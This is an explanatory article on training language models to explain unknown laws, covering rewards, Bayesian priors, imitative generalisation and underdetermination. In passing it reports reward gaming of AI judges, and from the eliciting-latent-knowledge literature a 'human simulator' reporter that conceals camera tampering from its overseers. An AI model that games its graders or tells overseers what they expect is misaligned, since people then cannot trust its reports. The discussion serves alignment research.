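# Rewarding a model for explaining hidden laws when the true laws are unknown: why correct predictions do not verify the explanation

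## What is the problem, and why can nobody mark the explanation right or wrong?

A language model can study a set of measurements and write, in ordinary language, an explanation of the rule that produced them. Developers train models to do this by rewarding good explanations. A grader who knows the rule can check the explanation against it. When nobody knows the rule, developers have to reward what they can measure, such as how well the explanation predicts new data, and a false explanation can also do well on those measures.

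The hidden law is the rule that generates the data. The explainer is the model in training, and the explanation is its written account of the law. The explanation must be legible, meaning that a person can read it, follow it and use it without the model. A neural network with a million fitted numbers may reproduce the data very closely without being legible.

*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sets this task in simulated worlds with unfamiliar physics. A language model places particles in a world and receives their trajectories. At the end it submits a short explanation of the physics and a Python function that computes the motion. The testers can grade the explanation because they wrote the world's laws, but they could not grade an explanation of real data whose laws are unknown.

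In reinforcement learning, the training program scores each of the model's outputs with a number called the reward, then adjusts the model to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) gives the usual form for language models. The model receives a question x and writes an answer y_pred. The reward is a function R(x, y_pred, y), where y is the known correct answer, and training raises the average reward. For an arithmetic question, R might be 1 if y_pred matches y and 0 otherwise.

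When the law is unknown, there is no y. If z stands for the explanation, the reward can only have the form R(x, z), which the program computes from the data and the model's own output. Researchers have tried several such rewards, including one that favours answers matching the majority of the model's other attempts. That reward measures agreement, so it would also reward a shared mistake. A second model or a person could judge the explanation instead, but *Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on training legal AI, describes such a reward as noisy, costly and open to gaming, since a capable model learns to satisfy the judge instead of the standard that the judge is supposed to apply.

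### A probe and a pull

A small invented world makes this easier to follow. A body pulls on a probe with force

F = e^(−r/10) / r²

where r is the distance between them, in arbitrary units, and e is the constant 2.718. The 1/r² part alone would be the inverse-square law familiar from gravity: double the distance and the pull drops to a quarter. The factor e^(−r/10) weakens the pull further, by a factor of about 2.7 for every ten units of distance. Physicists call a force that fades in this way "screened". The pull is 0.905 at r = 1, 0.383 at r = 1.5 and 0.205 at r = 2.

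The explainer receives readings of the pull at distances between 1 and 2, each with a small random error, but not the formula. It must state in words what governs the pull. A correct explanation would be roughly that the pull falls with the square of the distance and also fades exponentially, on a scale of ten units.

The training program can hold back some of the readings from the explainer and use them later to test its predictions. Testing on these held-out data reveals whether a model has merely memorised its readings, random errors included, because memorised errors do not help predict new readings. But each held-out reading is a number, such as 0.38 at a distance of 1.5, so the program can use it only to check a predicted number. It cannot check the sentence "the pull fades exponentially" this way, because the readings do not include a statement of the true law.

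### Where the answer key is missing

The most direct case comes from the physics of dusty plasma, a mixture of ions, electrons and small charged grains. No compact, precise formulas exist for the forces between the grains. In *Physics-tailored machine learning reveals unexpected physics in dusty plasmas*, Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2023) tracked the three-dimensional motion of groups of 9 to 18 grains floating in argon. They trained three neural networks together: one for the forces between grains, one for the forces from the surroundings, and one for the drag of the gas. They split each recording into ten time segments, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested on every segment. On the held-out segments, the predicted accelerations matched the measured ones with an R² above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit.

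That figure does not show whether the three forces are right. The networks had to match the sum of the forces, and, as Yu and colleagues point out, a good fit to the sum does not show that each part is correct. An error in one part can cancel an error in another. Laboratory recordings do not include the true forces, so the team checked for consistency instead. They calculated each grain's mass once from the drag and once from the forces between grains, and the two results agreed.

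A grader who relied on the textbook would have marked the team's discovery wrong. The team fitted the forces between grains at equal height to a standard screened force, which is the invented world's formula multiplied by (1 + r/λ), where λ is the screening length (10 for the probe). Conventional theory makes λ depend on the plasma alone, but in the fits it grew with the size of the grains. PNAS published the work in 2025 and later gave it a prize, and Emory University's *Emory scientists receive Cozzarelli Prize for discovery of new physics* (2026) counts it among the relatively few cases in which AI has been used to discover new physical laws. In that project, people put the networks' output into words. An explainer that writes its own account does that step itself, and the step needs checking as much as the fit does.

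Other sciences have the same problem. Xie, Long and colleagues (2026) note in *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* that real datasets rarely identify one complete mechanism. Grading against the explanation in the paper that published the data may favor one interpretation, and it rewards a model for having read the paper. To have a mechanism they could grade against, the team took mechanisms from other papers and used them to generate new outcomes under the conditions recorded in real datasets.

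Nobody has an answer key for the inside of a neural network either. A language model turns words into long lists of numbers, called activations, and turns these back into words. Researchers would like to know what information the activations encode, for instance that the model is undergoing a safety test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method for training a model to put activations into plain text. Since nobody knows what a given activation encodes, nobody can check the text directly. The texts sometimes mention details that were never in the conversation, and readers can catch these mistakes by looking at the conversation, but they have no transcript of the model's internal reasoning against which to check claims about it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that the explanations that matter most are the hardest to check,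 because the kinds of misbehaviour that most need detecting are often those that no other method can detect.

A strong predictor raises a similar problem about the outside world. Christiano, Cotra and Xu of the Alignment Research Center described it in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), using the example of a vault that guards a diamond. The predictor is a model that takes in camera footage and a planned sequence of actions, and outputs the footage the camera will record next. Some plans would tamper with the camera so that it still shows the diamond after the diamond is gone. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its computation. In this sense it "knows" about the tampering, though the footage shows nothing wrong.

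The developers therefore add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of training the reporter to give answers that match the predictor's information about the scene. People can supply correct answers for simple scenes, where they are sure what happened. But they care about the complicated scenes, where their own answers would often be wrong, so they have no reliable training data for those.

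Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that such training cannot distinguish. The "direct translator" converts the predictor's internal information into human terms. The "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from the footage and says that. On simple scenes, both give the same correct answers and earn the same score. If the people labeling the scenes make a mistake, the human simulator scores better because it copies the mistake. When a plan fools the camera, the human simulator says that all is well, while the direct translator reports the theft.

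Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no training strategy which relies only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest model, even when all the feedback during training is correct. In one of their examples, a model answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. If the developers have no measurement of sunshine, the reward cannot depend directly on whether the sun shone. The theorem does not establish how likely a particular training run is to produce an honest model.

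Some hidden things are later observed. Astronomers inferred Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and in September 1846 Johann Galle found it with a telescope, about one degree from its calculated position. Friedl and colleagues use the case to show how a better instrument can supply a missing answer. But a training program has to compute its reward with the instruments available at the time.

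In some current designs, the system grades its own explanations. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose to pair a predictor, which assigns probabilities to statements about the world, with a component that suggests intermediate statements in natural language, like the steps of a proof sketch. The predictor then estimates how probable those statements are. The aim is a predictor whose answers don't depend on the effects they would have. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that such a predictor can still be wrong if its data are thin or its starting assumptions poor. Its explanations would then be wrong too.

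### Why the predictions are not enough

A table of accurate predictions is enough for someone who only operates the probe between r = 1 and r = 2, but someone who wants to send it to r = 30 needs the law, because they have to know how the pull behaves where there are no readings. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) describes the general aim of science in the same way, as finding explanations that people can reuse across different settings. Wiemann and colleagues give the historical example of the Lorentz transformations, the equations that relate measurements made by observers in relative motion. Physicists had these equations before Einstein recognised that they follow from the constant speed of light. The equations were already correct, but it was the principle behind them that carried over to new problems.

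An explanation can also warn of a problem. In the vault example, one honest sentence about the camera would be enough to stop the plan. *Self-CTRL* (2026), a paper on training language models to describe their own behaviour, gives the example of a model that says it refuses requests exactly when they contain the word "bomb". This is a poor policy, but if the explanation is accurate, it tells an auditor that the model will turn away a customer who asks about bath bombs and will help with an explosive that goes by another name.

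An explanation also gives people much more to argue with than a list of predicted numbers does. A physicist who reads that the pull fades exponentially can ask what causes the screening, compare the claim with other forces, and propose a measurement at r = 30 to test it.

Models that predict equally well can differ in how much scientific insight their explanations provide. *EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 26 research problems from six fields. Each agent ran experiments, then submitted a written mechanism and a program that implements it. The team scored the program's predictions on held-out data, and two AI judges decided which of 306 scientific insights, listed with the help of experts in each field, someone could derive from the mechanism. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 47.4% on prediction, but GPT-6 Astra scored 29.4% on insight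 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 42.4%. The human scientists' own solutions scored 48.8% on prediction and 69.7% on insight. The list of insights drew partly on what those scientists had already found, which probably raises their insight score but doesn't affect the comparison between the two models.

### What a high reward might certify

A person who sees that an explanation earned a high reward may conclude that its predictions are right, that the explanation produced those predictions, or that the explanation is true. Each of these claims needs separate evidence.

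Held-out readings test the explainer's predictions. If its predictions for unseen distances between 1 and 2 are consistently close to the measured values, it predicts well in that range.

Whether the explanation produced the predictions depends on how the model works internally. The model could fit a curve to the readings, take its predictions from the curve, and add a sentence about gravity that played no part in them. If the reward scores the accuracy of the numbers and the quality of the writing separately, the model can do well on both without using its explanation to make the predictions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* describes the chess-playing machine that Wolfgang von Kempelen exhibited in the eighteenth century. Spectators looked inside, saw real machinery and assumed it played the game, but a hidden person chose the moves.

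An explanation can produce correct predictions and still be false. Suppose the explainer writes down a wrong law for the probe, calculates every prediction from it, and comes within the random error of every reading. No reading between 1 and 2 would then show that the law is wrong.

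## How can a reward be built without knowing the true law?

Because a wrong law can match every reading, rewarding predictions alone can leave several explanations tied. Developers can separate them by also scoring how short and how believable each explanation is. The result is the combined reward:

R(z) = Σ log p(y|x, z) − λ · length(z) + μ · plausibility(z)

Here z is the explanation. In the probe's world, x is the distance at which someone took a reading, and y is the pull they measured. The expression p(y|x, z) is the probability of that reading if the explanation is true. The program adds up (Σ) the logarithms of those probabilities for all the readings it uses for scoring, usually ones held back from the explainer. The developers choose the weights λ and μ, which set how much each extra word lowers the reward and how much the plausibility rating counts.

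### What each score measures

The prediction score is the sum of the logarithms. Computing it requires turning the explanation into numerical predictions. One way is to use a reader, a second model or a person who is given the explanation and a distance and states what pull to expect. Another is to translate the explanation into code that computes the predictions.

Suppose the probe's random errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.01. If a perfect prediction scores 0, a prediction that misses by m scores −(m/0.01)²/2. For the reading of 0.38 at r = 1.5, a reader using the correct explanation calculates 0.383, which scores about −0.05. If the explanation leaves out the exponential fading, the reader calculates 1/r² = 0.444, which scores below −20.

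The logarithm also penalises vagueness. "The pull gets weaker with distance" is true, but a reader who knows only this might think any value between 0 and 1 equally likely. That prediction scores −3.7, worse than a precise correct prediction but much better than a precise wrong one.

The brevity score is simpler because a program only counts words or symbols. It is meant to exclude explanations that pile up special cases, such as a list of every reading. Held-out data already rule out many of these, but they cannot rule out an extra clause that no reading tests, such as a claim that the pull reverses beyond r = 50. The length penalty lowers the score of an explanation that includes such a clause. It also favours a false law that is shorter than the true one.

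A judge, either a person or a model, gives the plausibility score by rating the explanation separately from its fit to the data. The score is meant to exclude explanations that are short and predict well but make little sense. If the experimenter moved the probe steadily outward during the session, the pull weakened with time as well as with distance. The explanation "The pull weakens as the session goes on" would then predict the held-out readings from that session. A judge who knows how forces usually behave would rate it low, but might also have rated the dusty-plasma discovery low.

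*LLM-Based Scientific Equation Discovery via Physics-Informed Token-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a reward of this shape to train a language model that proposes equations. The reward is a fit score minus a complexity penalty and a physics penalty. The fit score rises as the average squared error falls, and the complexity penalty depends on the number of symbols and operations in the equation. The physics penalty uses fixed physical constraints in place of a judge. It applies only once an equation fits reasonably well, because strict constraints early on can make the model discard promising forms.

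### The reward as a probability

The three scores may look like an arbitrary mixture, but probability theory gives a reason for adding them. Bayes' rule says how probable an explanation is after someone has seen the data D:

P(z|D) = P(D|z) · P(z) / P(D)

P(z) is the prior, the probability of the explanation before anyone looks at the data. P(D|z) is the likelihood, the probability of the data if the explanation is true. P(D) is the same for every explanation, so it does not affect their ranking. If the errors in different readings are independent, taking logarithms gives

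log P(z|D) = Σ log p(y|x, z) + log P(z) − constant

The sum is the prediction score, so if the brevity and plausibility terms together equal log P(z) up to an additive constant, the explanation with the highest combined reward is the most probable one given that prior and the readings. Strictly, this holds only if the sum includes the readings the explainer saw as well as the held-out ones.

A developer's choice of weights and judge implies a prior over explanations, even if the developer never mentions one. For any finite set of explanations, that prior is proportional to e^(−λ·length(z) + μ·plausibility(z)). With λ = 0.1 per word, an explanation ten words longer than an equally plausible rival starts out 2.7 times less probable. Setting both weights to zero makes every explanation equally probable in advance.

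*Bayesian symbolic regression* (2025), a paper on finding equations in data, describes the same sum as the length of a message. The sender first transmits the model, then whatever else the receiver needs to reconstruct the data. The most plausible model gives the shortest total message. Both parts are measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), so fit and complexity can be compared directly. In a hand-built reward, developers have to guess λ and μ, which set how much the scores count relative to each other.

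Under the Bayesian interpretation, the explanation ranked highest can still be false. When two explanations predict every reading equally well, their prediction scores are equal, so the prior alone determines their ranking, however many readings there are. And if the most probable explanation has a probability of only 3%, it is very likely false, even though each of its rivals is less probable.

The search matters as much as the prior. If nobody proposes that the pull fades exponentially, the highest reward goes to a wrong explanation. Even a search that finds a good explanation can end with a worse one. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) tested language-model agents on finding formulas in scientific data, and the agents did not consistently select the best of their own candidate laws.

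### Taking the prior from people

Paul Christiano (2020), in *Learning the prior*, proposed getting the prior from human judgment. He was worried about how neural networks generalize to new kinds of cases. This depends on details of their training, and their conclusions may be nothing like those a sensible person would draw from the same data, but a person can't read billions of examples.

The method, which later became known as imitative generalisation, divides the work so that nobody has to know the true law. People judge how plausible z, a text of background material such as rules of thumb, assumptions and estimates of important quantities, is on its face. They also judge how likely y is to be the answer to question x, taking z as given. Neither judgment requires a person to think about more than one data point at a time.

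The search needs far more of these judgments than people could supply, so two models learn to imitate them. M_prior(z) estimates the log probability that people would give to z, and M_L(y|x, z) estimates the log probability they would give to y if they assumed z. The program then searches for the z that maximises

M_prior(z) + Σ M_L(y|x, z)

This is the combined reward, with human judgments used for both the prior and the likelihood. It has no separate brevity score, so length counts only if it affects how plausible people find the text. After the search finds the best z, people use it to answer a sample of the new questions, and a third model learns to imitate those answers and answers the remaining questions.

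M_L must learn only from people's judgments. Christiano explained in reply to a reader that M_L is not trained to predict the underlying data well. If it were, it could learn the facts itself and predict well regardless of what z contained. As it is, a fact about the data can raise the score only if z contains it.

Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with Christiano, illustrated it in an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk research. The task is to label photographs of dogs by breed. In the training photographs every husky stands on snow, but in the new ones some stand on grass. The human labellers know what dogs are and have never learned the breeds. Here z is an instruction book for labelling, and two of the possible books are:

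- If there is snow in the picture, label it a husky.
- If the dog is grey and fluffy, with pointy ears and a wolf-like look, label it a husky.

If no other breed appears on snow, labellers do equally well on the training photographs with either book, so the prediction scores are the same. But people who know roughly what animals are think a breed's name is much more likely to depend on the dog than on the ground. If they think the snow rule is a thousand times less plausible, its book scores log 1000, or 6.9 points, lower than the other book. With the higher-scoring book, labellers also recognise the huskies on grass.

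The example works because the labellers already know the relevant fact about breeds. People may have no such knowledge about a new kind of force, and then their judgment adds little.

Christiano was excited about the method and fairly hopeful that researchers could solve its technical problems, but thought it might still fail for fundamental reasons. For example, finding the best text might be much harder than training a network on the data. One suggestion was to have people propose and revise texts, then train a model to imitate them and use that model to guide the search. Christiano also noted that the resulting predictions might not even be as good as those of a person who had spent years practising on the data.

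To compete with an ordinary neural network, z has to contain everything useful the network learned. Christiano first imagined z as a text far too long for anyone to write down, which another model would produce piece by piece on request. In later comments, Christiano moved away from this idea, expected z to be about as large as the network's parameters, and wondered whether the proposal merely restated the original problem.

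Barnes told AXRP that the method seemed like the right sort of direction, but that they had nothing yet that seemed likely to work. One difficulty was that an instruction book could consist only of "copy the output of this big neural network", which would get every training answer right without explaining anything. People would have to rate that book low enough for a real explanation to score higher, and a real explanation may be very hard to write. AlphaFold, for example, predicts protein structures, and Barnes thought that putting everything it has learned into text would be horribly inefficient.

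One possible solution is to let z be a neural network with written notes on what its parts do. People would use the notes to make predictions and would also judge whether the structure made sense. For example, they would be suspicious if the part that detects huskies took its input only from a snow detector.

### An early working version

The approach works when explanations are short and the data is simple. In *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, Ellis (2023) built a system that learns rules from a few examples. A language model proposes up to about a hundred plain-English rules from the examples, and a second step translates each rule into Python. The system weights each rule by its prior probability times its likelihood, and combines the rules' predictions according to these weights.

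One test was the Number Game, in which people see a few numbers that follow a hidden rule and judge which other numbers between 1 and 100 also follow it. Suppose the examples are 16, 8, 2 and 64. "Even numbers" covers 50 numbers, so if the examples are drawn at random from those, each has a probability of 1/50. "Powers of two" covers only 7, counting 1, so each has a probability of 1/7. Apart from a small allowance for error, the four examples therefore support "powers of two" (50/7)⁴, or about 2,600, times as strongly as "even numbers".

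The same arithmetic shows why the prior is necessary. The rule "2, 8, 16 or 64" merely lists the examples, but its likelihood is about nine times that of "powers of two" because it covers only four numbers. "Powers of two" can rank higher only if the prior makes such lists improbable.

Ellis estimated the prior from human behaviour without asking anyone to rate a rule. A small layer gave each English sentence a prior probability, and Ellis tuned this layer until the system's predictions matched people's judgments about the test numbers. In a second test, people and the system learned 112 logical rules about coloured shapes. With 100 proposals for each batch of examples, the system accounted for 81% of the variation in people's responses, and its accuracy was within 3% of theirs.

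The set of candidates limited what a comparison system could learn. It searched for rules built from 28 logical building blocks, taking about a billion search steps in all. It could not learn "shapes with the majority colour" because no combination of its blocks expressed that rule. People learned it quickly, as Ellis's system predicted.

A prior that matches human judgment also reproduces human mistakes. One rule picked out the largest shape only if it was also blue, but both people and the system seem to have learned to pick the largest of the blue shapes. When Ellis tuned the prior for accuracy, which required knowing the true rules, the system slightly outperformed people but matched their answers less well.

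Ellis's system avoids the ambiguity of English by scoring the Python translation of each sentence. A high weight therefore shows that the code fits the examples, but it supports the English sentence only if the translation is faithful. Ellis also considers it unclear whether the method can handle complex systems of rules.

In *Verbalized Particle Posterior*, Zhang, Lian and Li (2026) keep ten explanations at a time, have a language model revise them and, in one version, weight them by how well they predict. In one task, the hidden rule labelled a list of four integers 1 if the sum of its digits was even. The weighted group was 100% accurate in all three runs. An unweighted vote among five separately trained explanations averaged 67.2% accuracy because the wrong explanations outvoted the best one, which was always 100% accurate.

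This system does not assign explanations a prior probability, because Zhang and colleagues consider the probability of a whole text impractical to compute. The language model's prior knowledge affects only which explanations it proposes. If it proposes an absurd rule that fits the data as well as a sensible one, both get the same weight. The experiments used one language model and small artificial tasks.

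### One training step

These systems choose among explanations from a language model that stays the same. Reinforcement learning instead changes the model so that it writes better explanations. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several answers to the same question. *COPO* (2025) describes GRPO as making answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

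Suppose the explainer writes four explanations of the probe's readings. The program scores them on three held-out readings: 0.62 at r = 1.2, 0.38 at r = 1.5 and 0.26 at r = 1.8. The penalty is 0.1 points per word, and the judge's rating is already a log probability, so μ = 1. The lengths and ratings are invented.

| Explanation, in brief | Prediction score | Cost of length | Plausibility score | Combined reward | Difference from average |
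|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse-square pull that also fades exponentially | −0.1 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −4.1 | +17.9 |
| Inverse-square pull without fading | −60.3 | −1.2 | −1.0 | −62.5 | −40.5 |
| "The pull gets weaker with distance" | −11.1 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −11.7 | +10.3 |
| Correct law, plus an invisible body too far away to matter | −0.1 | −3.5 | −6.0 | −9.6 | +12.4 |

The average reward is −22.0. The program adjusts the explainer's parameters to make the wording of the unfaded law less likely and the wording of the other three explanations more likely. This reinforces even the vague explanation and the one with the invented body, because the unfaded law's low reward pulled the average below theirs. Training repeats this step many times with fresh samples. Once the explainer stops writing the unfaded law, the average of the other three is −8.5, and only the correct explanation without the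 extra body is above it.

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) ran this procedure on real data in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*. Their model read about a choice, such as $27 for certain or a gamble between $25 and $92, reasoned about it in words, and predicted what share of people would take each option. It wrote 12 answers to each problem. The main reward was 1 minus the gap between the predicted and actual shares, so an answer that predicted 60% when 70% of people took an option earned 0.9. A smaller reward encouraged the right format, including reasoning before the prediction. No score measured whether the reasoning was plausible or true.

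After training, the model predicted choices about as well as models trained to give the numbers directly. When the team replaced the human choices with artificial ones that always maximised the average payoff, the trained model's explanations changed to reflect that rule. This is encouraging, but the idea of maximising the average payoff appears many times in a language model's training text.

Zhu and colleagues subtracted the group average from each reward, as in the table. The usual version then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Either way, the method depends on differences between the samples. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) notes that learning stalls when the samples are too similar. So if all the sampled explanations contain the same false claim, comparing them gives the program no information about that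 claim.

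## Why can a false explanation predict as well as a true one?

Training can correct a false claim only if the claim lowers the reward of explanations that contain it. A claim that doesn't change the predictions doesn't change the prediction score. In the probe's world, a false law can match the true one at the measured distances and fail at others. A false account of why the pull weakens can even give the right number at every distance.

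### Equal where tested

Suppose the explainer writes that the pull follows an inverse-square law with a strength of 0.86:

F = 0.86/r²

This law has no exponential fading, but between r = 1 and r = 2 the true fading factor falls only from 0.90 to 0.82, so a constant 0.86 approximates it well there.

| Distance | True pull | 0.86/r² | Error of the false law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.905 | 0.860 | 5% too weak |
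| 1.5 | 0.383 | 0.382 | almost none |
| 2 | 0.205 | 0.215 | 5% too strong |
| 10 | 0.0037 | 0.0086 | 2.3 times the true pull |
| 30 | 0.000055 | 0.00096 | 17 times the true pull |

If readings are typically off by 10%, a dozen taken between r = 1 and r = 2 cannot reliably distinguish the two laws. Holding some back for testing does not help, because they come from the same range. Held-out readings can expose a law that was fitted to errors in the data, but the inverse-square law is wrong because it omits the fading, which makes little difference at these distances. About a hundred readings in this range would average out enough of the error to show the difference, as would a single reading at r = 10 that is also accurate to 10%.

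A more precise instrument would rule out the inverse-square law but not every rival. With a random error of 0.01, a few readings near r = 1 would be enough, because the inverse-square law is off by 0.045 there. But the law F = 0.908/r^2.14 stays within 0.0035 of the true pull from r = 1 to r = 2, so a hundred readings spread over that range would on average favour the true law by a factor of only about two. At r = 10, however, F = 0.908/r^2.14 gives 1.8 times the true pull.

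### Equal everywhere

Suppose two explanations both contain the correct formula but give different reasons for the fading. In one, the space between the body and the probe absorbs the pull. In the other, something carries the pull across and decays on the way.

In the absorption account, space removes a fraction dr/10 of the pull over each short distance dr. The share S that survives therefore obeys dS/dr = −S/10, so S = e^(−r/10). In the decay account, the carriers travel at speed v and last for an average time τ, so a fraction dt/τ of them decays in each short time dt. The journey takes a time r/v, so the share that arrives is e^(−r/(vτ)), which is the same factor if vτ = 10. In both accounts the pull also spreads over a sphere of radius r, which gives the 1/r².

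Nobody in this world can empty the space or change the carriers' speed, and neither process leaves anything behind to detect. The two explanations are therefore observationally equivalent, meaning they give the same predictions for every observation anyone can make. If only one of the processes occurs, one explanation is false, but its prediction score equals the other's.

Held-out readings can test what the two explanations have in common. If the pull at r = 10 were 0.0086, both would be wrong. But no number of readings, at any distance and however precise, can favour one over the other. Readings farther out can help someone choose between the inverse-square law and the true law, but someone choosing between absorption and decay needs grounds other than readings, or has to leave the cause open.

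### The argument from underdetermination

Philosophers call this problem underdetermination, which means that the evidence is not enough to settle what to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of someone who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. They cannot have bought six oranges, but they may have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples.

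Even a failed prediction can leave open what is wrong. Pierre Duhem argued in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1954, translated from a French book of 1914) that a physicist can never test one hypothesis alone. To get a prediction from it, the physicist also has to assume things about the instruments and the surroundings. Suppose someone who believes the inverse-square law measures the pull at r = 10 and gets 0.0037, where the law gives 0.0086. They can give up the law, or they can keep it and conclude that the instrument reads low on weak pulls or that an unseen body is pulling the other way.

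Sometimes this second course is the right one. Astronomers found Neptune because they kept Newton's theory when Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit. When Mercury strayed, they kept the theory again and proposed a planet called Vulcan closer to the sun. Vulcan did not exist, and Einstein's general relativity later explained Mercury's orbit.

Duhem also doubted that refuting one hypothesis could prove its rival. Even if physicists showed that light is not a stream of particles, they would not have shown that it is a wave, because it might be something nobody had thought of. In geometry, by contrast, if one of two contradictory theorems is false, the other is true.

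With numerical data it is easy to show that rivals always exist. Take any formula that passes exactly through readings at distances r₁, r₂, …, rₙ, and add

c · (r − r₁)(r − r₂) … (r − rₙ)

The added term is zero at every distance measured, so the new formula fits just as well whatever the value of c. Each of the infinitely many values of c gives different predictions between and beyond the readings. A reading at a new distance rules out all but one value, but adding a term with one more factor to the remaining formula again produces infinitely many formulas that fit every reading.

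The philosopher Nelson Goodman made a related point with the invented word "grue". Something is grue if it is green and examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every green emerald examined so far is also grue, so the same observations fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". The two claims disagree about emeralds that nobody examines before that date. In the probe, a comparable law would match the true formula up to r = 2 and make the pull zero beyond it. Norton (2003), in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, treats grue as a separate problem because it concerns whether people can justify extending any pattern at all.

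W. V. O. Quine went further than Duhem. He held that a person's beliefs form a web that meets experience only at its edges, so a surprising observation can lead to a change almost anywhere in it, even in logic. Quine (1975), in *On empirically equivalent systems of the world*, formulated a stronger thesis, roughly that every scientific theory has a rival that contradicts it, agrees with it on everything observable, and is not just a rewording of it. He left open whether this is true. Johannesson (2024), in *Quine's Underdetermination Thesis*, proved versions of it for a large class of theories, namely consistent ones whose axioms a mechanical procedure could list and that postulate infinitely many unobservable things. These proofs do not show that a scientist would take any of the rivals seriously.

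### The best of those considered

In practice, a training program can only compare the explanations that the explainer has written. Bas van Fraassen raised the same problem in *Laws and Symmetry* as an objection to inference to the best explanation, the rule that people should believe whichever available explanation accounts best for the evidence. The best available explanation may be only "the best of a bad lot". To believe it, someone must already think that the truth is probably among the candidates, and comparing them cannot show that.

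Suppose a racegoer thinks that one of six horses will probably win, and that horse No. 1 is the best of the six. It does not follow that No. 1 is more likely to win than to lose. Having to choose an option is also no reason to believe it will succeed. Van Fraassen borrows William James's example of a walker in the mountains who must jump a crevasse or spend the night in deadly cold. It makes sense to jump, but jumping does not show that the walker expects to get across. Reinforcement learning similarly has to favour some explanation in each group, even if none is true.

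Van Fraassen also makes a stronger argument against the rule. There are probably many theories, most of which nobody has formulated, that explain the evidence as well as the best current one. They contradict one another, so most of them are false. If nothing sets the current theory apart from the others, it is probably false too. Van Fraassen thinks this argument is flawed, but holds that defenders of the rule cannot use his diagnosis of the flaw without giving up the rule.

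Philosophers disagree about how serious the objection is. Dellsén, in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, distinguishes replies that accept the objection and revise the rule from replies that call the objection fallacious, incoherent or misguided. Davey, in *There Are No Bad Lots*, argues that the objection refutes only poorly formulated versions of the rule, and offers a version that avoids it. Whoever is right, the combined reward has no term for the chance that every explanation in the group is false.

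Kyle Stanford, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry on underdetermination, argues from history that theories often have rivals that nobody has considered. Physicists moved from Aristotle's mechanics to Descartes's, then to Newton's and then to modern theories. Each time, the evidence taken to support the old theory also supported the later one, which nobody had yet conceived. Stanford concludes that today's theories probably have such rivals too. A rival only has to fit the evidence collected so far, as the inverse-square law fits the readings between 1 and 2, and need not be observationally equivalent to the current theory.

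In *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, Dellsén replies that a theory's chance of having an undiscovered rival depends on social and historical factors, such as how scientific communities work and how long the theory has been around. If many people have independently looked for a rival for decades and found none, that is some evidence that none exists. An explanation a model has just written has no such record. Sampling more explanations from the same model is a weak substitute, because the samples may all miss the same possibility.

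### What realists say in reply

Scientific realists hold that the success of mature theories is a good reason to think those theories are at least approximately true, including their claims about things nobody can observe. Some of the realists' answers to underdetermination help an explainer more than others.

One answer is that theories that fit the same data can deserve different degrees of confidence. Worrall (2009), in *Underdetermination, realism and empirical equivalence*, separates theories that agree on the data in hand from theories that agree on everything observable. One can always build a rival that agrees on the data in hand, but Worrall sees no reason to count it as equally well supported. Larry Laudan similarly objected that defenders of underdetermination show only that many responses to the evidence are logically possible, then write as if all of them were reasonable. Quine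 could answer that standards of reasonableness are also part of the web of belief, and so are open to revision.

This is a good answer to the formula with the added product, which nobody would propose except to make a philosophical point. It helps less against F = 0.86/r², which is simple, resembles familiar physics, and is what a sensible person might write down after seeing only the readings between 1 and 2.

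Realists also give special weight to novel predictions, which concern facts that weren't used to build the theory. Anyone can adjust a law to fit the readings they have, but if it then gives the right answer somewhere quite different, luck is a much less convincing explanation. For example, the faded law would gain this kind of support if an explainer learned it from readings between 1 and 2 and then correctly predicted 0.0037 at r = 10. Newton's theory had such a success with Neptune, yet it is false and gets Mercury's orbit slightly wrong. A novel success therefore supports a law in the conditions where it was tested, and may count for less elsewhere. It cannot favour absorption over decay, because both make the same predictions.

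Many realists doubt that serious, observationally equivalent rivals are common. The philosopher Philip Kitcher's position is that critics should produce a rival first, and then scientists can judge whether it threatens their confidence. The known examples come mostly from highly mathematical physics. Norton lists a few that arose in real science:

- Newton's mechanics gives the same predictions whichever state of constant motion counts as absolute rest.
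- Einstein's special relativity and an adjusted version of Lorentz's ether theory agree on how moving clocks slow down and moving rods shrink, but disagree about why.
- Cartan and Friedrichs reproduced the motions of Newton's theory of gravitation with a theory of spacetime.

Norton thinks such examples undermine the case they are meant to support. If an author can prove in a short article that two theories agree on everything observable, the theories must be very similar in structure. They may then be one theory in two wordings, with a few extra parts, like the state of absolute rest, that correspond to nothing physical. *The Identical Rivals Response to Underdetermination* (Frost-Arnold and Magnus, 2010) discusses this reply and calls it the identical rivals response. The philosopher John Earman, by contrast, thought a few real examples were enough to raise the worry that people find so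 few others only because they lack imagination.

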